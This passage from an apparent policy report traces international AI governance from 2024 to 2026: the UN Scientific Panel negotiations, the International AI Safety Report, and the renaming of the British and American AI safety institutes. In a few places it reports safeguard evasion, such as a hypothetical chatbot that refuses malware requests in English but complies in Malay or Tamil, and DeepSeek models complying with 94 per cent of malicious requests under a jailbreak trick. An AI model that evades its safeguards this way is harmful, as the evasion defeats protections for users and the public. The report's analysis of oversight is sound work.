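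The narrower scope was partly a response to the UN. Bengio wrote that a tighter focus would help the report complement other efforts, including the UN Panel. The 2025 edition covered six "systemic" risks, meaning risks to society as a whole, while the 2026 edition covered two, the labour market and human autonomy. One of the dropped chapters was about the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. Avoiding duplication makes sense for two bodies with limited staff. But the UN Panel had not yet published anything, so for the moment neither body had a report covering the subjects that matter most to many developing countries.

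Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft read drafts of both editions, which describe the dangers of products like theirs. The companies have no vote, and the writers take up reviewers' comments "where appropriate". But a company can correct a statement about its own model using information that only it has, which the writers cannot easily check.

The report relies on published sources, and Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that it had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. The institutes might have been most useful in filling that gap. None of the writers in either edition lists an AI safety institute as an employer. The British institute provides the report's administrators, but what it learns about models in confidence stays out of the report unless someone publishes it first.

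### The Secretary-General's advisory body

The UN Secretary-General proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, three years before it first met. By that first meeting, it had received more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The 39 members came from 33 countries and from governments, companies and civil society, and they served in their personal capacity. They describe their final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), as a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full.

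Their main complaint was that most of the world had no part in existing efforts. They looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group.

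The advisory body also found that the membership of the summit process kept changing. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministerial statement in Seoul six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul statement. A government outside the core group could not be sure that it would have a place at the next meeting or that the same countries would attend.

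The advisory body's first recommendation was an international scientific panel. Between 30 and 50 experts, nominated by governments or by themselves, would serve in their personal capacity for an initial three to five years. They would write a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. The panel would reach its findings independently, and the plan included no step for governments to approve the text. A steering committee would draw up the research agenda, but the advisory body did not specify who would sit on the committee.

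The plan also had the panel build on existing work, including that of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that has since merged into the OECD's work) and the report that Britain had commissioned. The list left out AI safety institutes, although elsewhere the advisory body welcomed them as a national answer to gaps in governance. The recommendation closest to the institutes' work was a "standards exchange", which would have kept a register of definitions and standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems.

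In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Compact included two of the advisory body's recommendations, the scientific panel and the dialogue on governance (The Global Observatory, *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, 2025), but not the standards exchange. Member states still had to negotiate the terms of the panel and the dialogue. The advisory body had finished its work, so it could not defend its design for them.

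### Proposals for dividing the work

By the summer of 2024, Britain was managing one scientific report and a second was on its way at the UN. Pouget and colleagues wanted both. The UN would produce a broad report every few years with governments closely involved, while a yearly report would cover advanced AI, with governments doing little more than endorsing the scientists' list of questions. They wanted to keep the two separate because governments differ over what they want to know. Many care more about missing the benefits of AI than about its dangers, and a single report meant to please everyone would be slow and vague about both.

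They wanted a loose link between the two reports. The UN could sign an agreement formally requesting the yearly report as an input to its own, and the two bodies could share advisers or attend each other's meetings. They advised against tying the publication of one report to the other, since a dispute at the UN would then delay the scientific report. They also warned the UN not to rely on the scientists' report as its only source on advanced AI, because countries that had no part in writing it might reject its findings. They did not consider formal links essential. The UN had drawn on the Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government, because of its quality.

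Deciding who should host the scientists' report after Britain was harder. Pouget and colleagues compared three candidates on competence, independence, robustness (the ability to withstand political and commercial disputes) and global inclusiveness. They rated the network of institutes, which did not formally exist yet, strong on robustness, mixed on independence, weak on inclusiveness and uncertain on competence. The OECD was strong on competence and mixed on the other three criteria. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, did well on independence and inclusiveness but depended on funding from one project to the next. Pouget and colleagues did not choose between the three, and suggested that Britain might have to continue as host for a while, which it has done.

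These ratings were rough, as the paper acknowledged. Kwan Yee Ng, who co-wrote the paper, was also not a disinterested observer, having belonged to the writing group of the British-commissioned report. The robustness rating has held up least well. It rested on the assumption that a small group of friendly governments with a technical task was unlikely to fall out badly, but by early 2026 one of the Network's two leading members had stopped backing the report that the Network would have hosted.

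China was the obvious test of inclusiveness. It had nominated a member of the report's advisory panel but had no place in the Network. Adan and colleagues proposed tiers of membership so that the Network could involve China without a full commitment. Countries with well-developed institutes would be core members with votes. China might join working groups as a non-voting associate, or individual Chinese institutions might attend as observers. Their candidates included a governance institute at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab, and a model-testing think tank inside China's industry ministry. They thought short, fixed-term projects would be the safest start, because a failure would do little damage.

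Adan and colleagues were warier of companies. They thought an AI developer could be an observer and help a working group on subjects such as test methods, where industry has much of the expertise. But it should not sit in a group that decides what the Network works on, because that would invite capture or at least the appearance of it. They also advised against giving the whole Network access to models before release, although some companies already gave it to individual institutes. The information could help rivals copy dangerous capabilities, companies preferred to deal with governments one at a time, and the Network had no way to pressure a company that refused. The UN's 193 members had little chance of sharing such access if ten mostly allied governments could not.

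As a partial answer, Pouget and colleagues suggested that a trusted intermediary could receive confidential data from companies and filter, combine and anonymise it before publication, for use in either report. They thought AI safety institutes were well placed to do this. It would help the UN more than administrative work, but it would also let the institutes decide which evidence the rest of the world saw.

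### Speed, expertise and legitimacy

Most of these proposals assume a trade. Adan and colleagues write that the Network could offer the UN speed and technical expertise and gain legitimacy and inclusiveness in return. Similarly, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, rated a group of the Seoul signatories high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and gave a globally inclusive group the reverse ratings. The ratings were the authors' judgement, and the global group was a committee of the two main private standards organisations, not a UN body.

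The record on speed is more mixed than the scores. The UN advisory body produced its interim report in under two months and its final report within eleven. Bengio's team took about six months to produce an interim report and fourteen to produce the full edition, but it had more to do, since reviewing hundreds of scientific papers takes longer than drafting recommendations. Even so, experts working for the UN can clearly write fast when no government has to approve the text. The UN was slow to get started, with three years between the proposal for an advisory body and its first day. The Network held its first meeting only six months after the Seoul statement, partly because it had hardly any rules to agree on.

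Small groups do have an advantage when something changes at the last minute. Bengio's writers finished the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results for its new model o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach. Bengio added a note to the front of the report explaining the results and what they might mean for the risks. He could not have done that in a few weeks if governments had needed to approve every line.

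The claim about expertise confuses the expertise of the International AI Safety Report's writers with that of the institutes. Most of the writers came from universities and think tanks, and the UN can appoint similar people, including Bengio himself. The institutes contributed a secretariat that understood the subject, which Pouget and colleagues considered very helpful and hard for the UN to reproduce. The report could use the institutes' test results only once they were published.

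The strongest argument for the UN is legitimacy, mainly because of the 118 absent countries. But a UN process does not necessarily give every government a say. The Secretary-General chose the members of the advisory body, whereas 30 governments could send their own nominees to comment on Bengio's drafts. The UN could add a vote in the General Assembly, where countries with no institute and no AI industry have the same vote as Britain or the United States. The advisory body's plan for a panel of independent experts had to go through the Assembly next, and governments that had played no part in drafting it could change it there.

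## 2025: Member states negotiate the rules for expert advice on AI

In November 2024 the president of the UN General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead negotiations on the scientific panel and the dialogue that the Global Digital Compact had promised, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Governments began negotiating in January 2025 and took eight months. Companies, academics and campaigners had little part in the negotiations. The timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists one consultation with them in February and one information session in April. Each lasted a couple of hours, according to Rahimi-Midani's *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (2025).

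### From two committees to one panel

On 28 February, Costa Rica and Spain first circulated a list of ideas, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It proposed that the Panel would draw on "existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks", a phrase broad enough to cover both the AI safety institutes and the Network. A selection committee would oversee the choice of experts. The Panel could also start research on gaps in countries' AI skills and resources, as well as review existing work.

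The zero draft of 19 March, the first full text, came less than three weeks later and omitted the phrase about national initiatives. It proposed a panel in two tiers. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, which would choose the research areas, set up working groups and oversee everything the Panel published. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with equal numbers from each of the UN's regional groups, to contribute to the reports. Governments would therefore have voted on two thirds of the Panel's members, but the Secretary-General's appointees would have controlled what it published.

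Business groups commented early. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) proposed an amendment that would have had the Panel collate information from bodies "such as the OECD and AI Safety Institutes" and confined it to knowledge that others had already produced. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), which represents technology companies, also wanted the Panel to build on existing research, and called it essential that company experts sit on the Panel. The final resolution limits the Panel to existing research, but it doesn't mention the institutes or the OECD, or reserve seats for companies. The lobbying may have had little effect, since the zero draft already described the annual report as a synthesis of research trends.

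The first revision, on 15 May, merged the two tiers into a single panel of 40 and added a body of governments called the Plenary on AI. The Plenary would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give input, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary from a civil society project that followed the talks. A committee of 20 would appoint the experts. The Plenary would elect half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would name the other half. The revision also removed "capabilities" from the zero draft's list of what the Panel would assess about AI, leaving only opportunities, risks and impacts. Measuring capabilities is much of what the institutes do, although the Panel can still discuss them as a source of risk.

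Governments discussed the Plenary at three meetings in May, and by 4 June it had been removed from the draft. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the second revision also removed the appointment committee. The Secretary-General would now propose 40 names and the Assembly would appoint them. New wording made independence a guiding principle and required reports to be "non-prescriptive". In other respects, the text that went to the UN General Assembly in June was weaker on independence than the zero draft. It only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the zero draft had required, and it no longer mentioned outside experts.

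The third revision, which reached the UN General Assembly on 24 June, made disclosure compulsory again. It also barred UN employees, allowed no more than two members of the same nationality and let the Panel consult outside experts informally. The fourth, received on 17 July, applied the limit to affiliation instead of nationality and dropped the reference to nominations by member states. A fifth revision followed on 1 August, according to the document list in *AI governance cooperation* (2025). The final text includes both limits and restores the reference to nominations.

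On 26 August the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which shows that no member state objected strongly enough to request one. The same morning, the United States requested a recorded vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the UN record of the meeting. It did not request a vote on the AI resolution, but in February 2026 it requested a recorded vote on the Panel's members.

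The table sets the drafts against the five questions about independence from the first section.

| Question | Zero draft, March | Revisions, May to July | Resolution, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the topic? | The Expert Committee defines research areas | First revision: a plenary of governments gives input. Later ones: governments give views once a year, then up to twice | The Panel, within a broad non-military mandate; governments give views up to twice a year |
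| Who chooses the experts? | The Secretary-General appoints 20, the Assembly elects 40 | First revision: a committee of 20. Later ones: the Secretary-General proposes, the Assembly appoints | As in the later revisions, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees |
| Who pays? | Voluntary donors; UN bodies supply a secretariat | Second revision: UN support must come from existing resources. Third: donations become public | Existing UN resources and public donations |
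| Who approves the text? | The Expert Committee oversees all outputs | Second to fourth revisions: no clause | No clause |
| Who may publish disagreement? | No clause | Second to fourth revisions: no clause | No clause |

### What the governments wanted

Tony Oweke negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, and later wrote about the talks. The bloc wanted a larger say in nominations and what Oweke calls a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel guidance on its administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments could influence the Panel.

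Other accounts describe the same split but suggest that the developing countries wanted more than a tenuous link. In June 2025, *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, reported that the bloc could not support the second revision and that its position centred on "the primacy of member states". When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) listed among its priorities a meaningful part in nominations and the continuation of both bodies "under a strong intergovernmental framework". Rahimi-Midani reports that Iran, a member of the bloc, went further and declared that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". Oweke may remember the bloc's position as milder than it was, or the bloc may have asked for more in public than it expected to get.

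On the other side, Denmark told the Assembly on behalf of the European Union that the EU had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence. There is no reason to doubt this, but independence also suited the richer countries, which have more AI researchers and could expect to do well if expertise decided who got a seat. Countries with few such researchers are more likely to be heard in a body of governments, much as small states in the IPCC are in its approval sessions.

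Global Partners Digital called the second revision a "clear regression" because it made appointments more state-centric. That description is fair, since the Assembly would now vote on the members without a committee in between. But governments had also lost the Plenary, which would have given them a regular forum for steering the Panel after its members were appointed. This loss probably matters more for technical independence, because the Plenary could have commented on every draft, whereas a government that helps choose an expert cannot be sure what the expert will write.

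Developing countries gained a little on nominations and almost nothing on oversight. Under the June drafts, the Secretary-General was to consider nominations from member states "and other nominations". Under the final text, he gives due consideration only to those from member states, although anyone may still answer the open call. In place of the Plenary, governments can hear from the Panel's co-chairs and respond at the Assembly up to twice a year.

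According to Oweke, nearly everyone wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, because industry pays for so much AI research and tends to favour commercial uses over the study of effects on society. Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance. Several of these agencies have mandates on AI and compete for shrinking donor funds, and Oweke describes them lobbying governments for wording that would strengthen their position. The zero draft had named the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO to run the secretariat, but negotiators deleted the names in June.

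### The Oxford design

On 28 April, while governments were still discussing the zero draft, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) published the most detailed alternative, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a University of Oxford white paper. They wanted to give governments a formal part in the report without letting any single government block it.

Their design had three levels:

- An Advisory Council of 40 member states, which the General Assembly would elect for three years. It would approve the experts and the annual report.
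- An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people, which would write the annual report. Nobody whom a government or company currently employed could join, though former employees could.
- Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 further experts, on capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each would report every six months, and up to three of its members could have ties to industry.

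Any state on the council could have added a dissenting footnote to the annual report, but changing the wording would have taken a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 states took part. This would have removed the main weakness of line-by-line approval, which is that a single delegation can hold up a sentence. The working groups would also have published their own drafts before the council saw the annual report, so anyone could have compared the two and seen whether the council had weakened the text.

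But the voting rule has its own problems. Approving the report as a whole would also take two thirds, so 14 states could withhold approval and perhaps delay a report until it was out of date. A large enough majority could also overrule the scientists on a scientific point, whereas IPCC authors have some power to refuse a change that the evidence does not support. Morse and colleagues based their proposal partly on the councils of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The atomic agency's board approves safety standards, which involve a political choice about how much risk to accept. But whether an AI model can break into a hardened network is a factual question, which 27 governments cannot settle by voting.

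The design gave AI safety institutes an unusually large role as organisations. Morse and colleagues proposed that the British institute represent institutes elsewhere as vice-chair of the working group on capabilities and risks. It already had experience running the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, and its presence would help keep the two reports consistent. But the ban on government employees would have kept the institute's own scientists off the Expert Committee. The founding resolution gave institutes no such role and did not bar government employees.

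Governments never adopted the Oxford design, and the history of the drafts suggests why. The Plenary in the first revision would have had much weaker powers than the Oxford council, and it lasted less than three weeks. Richer countries would not accept a body with the power to comment, so they were very unlikely to accept a council with the power to rewrite. The white paper's detail was another obstacle, because governments would have had to agree on voting thresholds, four working groups and two outside advisory councils while negotiators were cutting detail to reach any agreement. Giving the British institute a permanent role would probably also have annoyed countries that had no institute.

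### How the final clauses protect the Panel

Under the founding resolution, governments can influence who sits on the Panel and whether it continues, but they have no formal control over what it writes. The UN General Assembly did not include a step for governments to approve reports, though it did not prohibit one either. The UN's statement that the findings need no approval is based on this omission.

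Governments have more power over the Panel's future. The second revision had said only that a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027 would cover the Panel and the Global Dialogue. From the third revision onwards, the Assembly could decide at that review whether their terms of reference should continue. The first members will still have more than a year left of their three-year terms, so a panel that embarrasses powerful governments in its first two reports will have reason to worry that it won't get to write a third. The zero draft would have let members serve a second term, but the resolution does not mention renewal, so it is unclear whether an expert who wants to stay on must keep governments happy.

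All members serve in their personal capacity and must commit to "scientific independence and integrity". This commitment applies to the experts but not to their employers. If a ministry told its scientist what to write, the scientist would break the commitment by complying, but the ministry would not violate the resolution.

The resolution protects the Panel from company influence less than the wide agreement on the need for protection would suggest. Company employees can join the Panel, and the resolution encourages the private sector to donate. The main safeguards are that no company can have more than two employees on the Panel, members must disclose their interests, and donations must be public. Four of the 40 members appointed in 2026 work mainly for large American technology firms, according to Oweke, who doubts that the Panel can be kept free of their influence. The resolution also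 does not require members' disclosures to be published. Candidates submit them with their nominations and must keep them up to date, but the word "public" appears only in the clause on donations, which does not specify whether amounts or conditions must be published. A year later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had named its donors but had not published the amounts, the conditions or any member's interests.

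The safeguards against the UN's own agencies have been only partly effective. The ban on UN employees is clear, but deleting the three bodies named in the zero draft's secretariat clause did not keep them out, because the resolution left the arrangements to the Secretary-General. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with members from the other two, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The Panel can also ask the secretariat for help on matters of substance.

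Two further limits concern subject matter. First, reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe what happens when a government requires safety tests but should not tell governments to require them. This probably helps the experts, since it gives governments less reason to dispute their conclusions. Second, the final preamble restricts the Panel's activities to "the non‑military domain", whereas the second revision only noted that the Compact dealt with non-military matters. Global Partners Digital warned in June that this could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses, and the drafters never specified which of these systems the Panel may cover.

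### An institute with a result to submit

Suppose Singapore's AI safety institute finds that a popular chatbot refuses to help write malicious software when asked in English but often agrees when asked in Malay or Tamil. The institute wants the UN Panel to consider this in its next annual report. The resolution contains no procedure for submitting evidence, so the institute has to look for a general clause that would allow it.

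The simplest way for an institute to contribute to the Panel's work is to publish its research. The resolution does not limit "existing research" to journal articles or peer-reviewed work, so a technical report on the institute's website would qualify. But the Panel can leave the report out without explaining why.

It would be useful to test whether the chatbot also fails in Swahili or Arabic, but the same phrase in the panel's mandate prevents members from running the test, and the mandate gives them no budget to commission one. They could tell the institute informally that they were interested, but Singapore's government would in effect decide whether the question got answered, because it would decide whether to pay for the work.

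The Panel might also ask the institute for advice. Under the zero draft, the Expert Committee could have invited outsiders to "engage with the working groups", which suggests sustained involvement. Under the final text, the Panel "may also consult informally with external experts". If consulted, the institute's scientists could explain their methods and correct a misunderstanding before publication, which would be valuable because the test is easy to misread. They would have no right to see how the Panel used their advice, or to know whether the chatbot's developer had also advised it.

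One of the scientists could apply to join the Panel, but not in time for this result. The only open call so far ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, members serve for three years, and the resolution has no clause on replacing a member who leaves. The scientist would also compete for two places with every other Singaporean candidate, including university researchers with longer publication lists. A successful applicant could draw colleagues' attention to the finding, but would have to disclose working for the institute that produced it. The resolution does not say whether the scientist could then take part in deciding how much weight to give the finding.

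Singapore's diplomats could also describe the result at the twice-yearly exchange between the Assembly and the Panel's co-chairs, and ask why the Panel had not covered it. The question would be hard to ignore. But raising it there would also turn a technical finding into one government's position, and a country that distrusted Singapore might discount it for that reason.

The Panel could make less use of other parts of the institute's report. If the institute recommended that developers test safeguards in every language they offer, the Panel could report the recommendation but not endorse it. If the institute found that the chatbot also helped to plan drone strikes, the non-military limit would exclude that finding. It is less clear whether the limit would exclude findings about malicious software, since both criminals and armies use it.

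Confidential evidence is the hardest case. Suppose the developer had lent the institute an unreleased version of the chatbot on condition that the results stayed private, and that version did worse than the released one. No clause specifies whether the Panel may receive such results, keep them secret or rely on evidence that its readers cannot check. The institute would probably have to withhold the results. The Panel might then underestimate the problem from the published tests, even though everyone had acted in good faith.

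Some of this would be easier if national bodies reported to the Panel in a common format. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University suggested in The Global Observatory in 2025 that new national bodies, including AI risk institutes, could evaluate their own countries' situation under shared guidance and send the data to the Panel. The World Health Organization already uses a similar method to monitor epidemics. Fournier-Tombs acknowledged that national reports vary in quality and that many arrive late or incomplete. Most countries also have no AI institute to write such a report. The founding resolution does not prevent such a system, but it does not oblige any government to take part.

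The resolution contains no rules of procedure, where the Singaporean institute would expect to find most of what it would need to know. Such rules would normally cover what counts as evidence, who reviews drafts, whether the Panel decides by vote or consensus, when a member must withdraw and how a minority can publish its view. In the IPCC, governments set these rules together. At the UN, they could not agree on a full set of principles and, according to Oweke, adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. This left the Panel's own co-chairs and vice-chairs to set the rules.

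This gives the experts more freedom than any clause in the drafts would have, since they can protect dissent or publish a list of everyone they consult without asking a government. It also makes the protections depend on a few people who have other jobs and little experience of the UN. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues were still asking how the Panel chose its priorities and what it did when members disagreed. The institute would have had no one to ask in August 2025, because the Panel had no members until February 2026.

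## 2025 to early 2026: Governments change what their institutes are for

In 2025, member states argued over how much control governments should have over the UN Panel. Britain and the United States already controlled their own institutes, and that year a minister in each country changed the institute's name and tasks with a single announcement.

### Britain: from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home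 Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had been doing little on bias, and it mostly lost the chance to take the subject up later. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that other programmes in the ministry would deal with bias. He added that he had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role in testing AI models", whether open or closed and wherever they came from. The institute's scientists might well have chosen to do that anyway, but in Britain the minister decides which topics the institute works on.

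Critics objected mainly to what the government had left out. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treats the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI.

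The same press release announced an agreement on using AI in public services with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. A different government unit had negotiated the agreement, but a government that hopes to build services on a company's models has some reason to prefer favourable findings about them. There is no sign that the institute was lenient with Anthropic. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Anthropic's published account of its Mythos and Fable models lists several weaknesses that the British institute found.

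Since then the institute has mostly gained. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight*. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. Two days earlier, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The turn to security probably helped the institute win funding, since a finance ministry can see the value of an institute that finds such flaws first.

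### The United States: from safety to standards, then silence

On 3 June 2025, U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, though it was to focus on "demonstrable risks". It would also assess "adversary" AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them and track how widely people used foreign AI.

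According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, CAISI must also represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This matters especially at the UN, where an American evaluator who explains a test result to other governments works for a body with an official duty to oppose some of the regulations they might adopt in response. Even if the evaluator is honest, a delegate who knows of that duty has a reason to doubt it.

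In autumn 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 sets of tests. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Other institutes could check much of this because the DeepSeek models are downloadable. But *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, opens with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declaring that "American AI dominates". Readers in other countries might reasonably stop before they reach the test results.

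In 2026 the White House began to intervene directly. In April it forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. To take the post, Burns had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic, a former employer, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Some officials thought the real reason for his removal was the administration's feud with Anthropic.

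In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed sources, adds that CAISI continued testing internally. In a protest letter, Republican senator Budd (2026) points out that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decide when to share assessments with AI developers and researchers.

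The halt was partial. On 17 July CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, and its joint test of Kimi K3 with the British institute came out later that month. However, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained in August that CAISI no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers. The DeepSeek evaluation had covered this, finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. It is unclear why CAISI dropped the subject.

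By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists almost the same tasks as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre still had no permanent head. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would mute the centre's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it money and attention.

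The centre still publishes on how to test AI systems, but it has largely stopped publishing its test results, which the UN Panel cannot get from a methods paper. Associated Press went too far when it also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In early December NIST was asking for comments on the centre's draft guidance about "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a task.

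### Whether legal form protects an institute

A natural guess is that an institute is safer the further it sits from a minister. The members' arrangements vary enough to check this, at least roughly:

| Member | Host | Publishing by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | A ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests of named models, including American ones |
| United States | NIST, a technical agency inside the Commerce Department | Mostly guidance since the June halt, with tests of two Chinese models in July |
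| Japan | The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry | Guidance on its own website |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University, whose Digital Trust Centre the government chose as its institute | Guidance on its own website, and the Network's joint document |
| Canada | A ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Guidance, including a case for wide disclosure |

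The guess that distance from politicians protects an institute's independence fits these cases poorly. The American centre is part of NIST, a measurement agency one step removed from politicians, yet it lost control of its own publications. The British institute sits inside a ministry and publishes freely. Singapore's institute is based at a university, which should help, but neither it nor Japan's has faced a public dispute like the American one. Japan AISI, for instance, offers advice on handling AI incidents, which is unlikely to anger a powerful ally or a large company.

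Money doesn't explain the difference either, though the gap is large. The Associated Press puts the budget of CAISI, the American centre, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer estimates about $15 million for 2026, counting half of a two-year loan from another government fund. A small budget makes an institute easier to ignore, and CAISI played only a marginal part in the government's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, even though it seems to have tested the model days earlier. But the White House stopped the reports because of what they might reveal, and a larger budget wouldn't have changed that.

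A firmer basis in law might help more. No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so an administration can rewrite them or sideline the centre without asking Congress. A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but officials could still ask it to withhold its findings unless the law also gave it a right to publish.

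The British institute's freedom to publish also depends on its ministers' goodwill. So far the ministers have liked what it publishes, or at least found it useful. Nobody knows how they would treat a finding that embarrassed a company they were courting.

### Access to models, and the price of it

CAISI gets developers' permission to test models before release by signing agreements with them. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements to suit the administration's priorities, so all five leading American developers now took part.

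Under these agreements a developer lends CAISI a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see its underlying capabilities. Staff from other agencies may take part, and testing can happen in classified settings. The results help the developer fix problems and help the government learn what upcoming models can do. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but it has published only a few. Officials soon removed even the announcement of the new agreements from the government's website.

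All of this is voluntary, so an institute has reason not to publish anything damaging without warning. Usually, the company instead reports the institute's findings in a "system card", the document that developers issue with a new model. The British institute's findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were published this way, as were its findings on Mythos and Fable. This is much better than secrecy, but the company chooses the wording and has a strong incentive to emphasise the weaknesses it has already fixed.

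Confidentiality also skews what the rest of the world sees. The best-known assessments that CAISI has published since its renaming are of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. All three are downloadable Chinese models, so CAISI needed no company's permission to test them. Much of what it knows about unreleased American models comes under agreements and stays inside the government. Even if every report is accurate, anyone who relied on CAISI's published work would learn a lot about the faults of Chinese models but rather little about those of the American models that usually outperform them. The British institute's tests of American models correct some of this imbalance, which is a good reason for the UN Panel not to depend on any one institute.

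National security also limits what institutes share. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of its ministry, ISED, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain what they tested, why and how, but withhold dangerous details. The British institute's summary of the argument gives the examples of test questions about weapons or hacking, and methods that defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because developers might train later models on them. This approach could work well for the UN, because diplomats need to know that a model can help make a pathogen but don't need the instructions.

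Informing the UN is harder when a government classifies the conclusion as well. An institute can share a secret with one trusted ally under an agreement, as the British and American institutes do with each other, but not with 193 member states, some of which employ the hackers it is worried about. In practice it can tell the UN only what it is willing to tell everyone. The NSA's director may have to agree before even American researchers learn of a result, so the UN would learn of it much later. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports, had not released it in September, so other governments could not read the rules.

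### The Network turns to measurement

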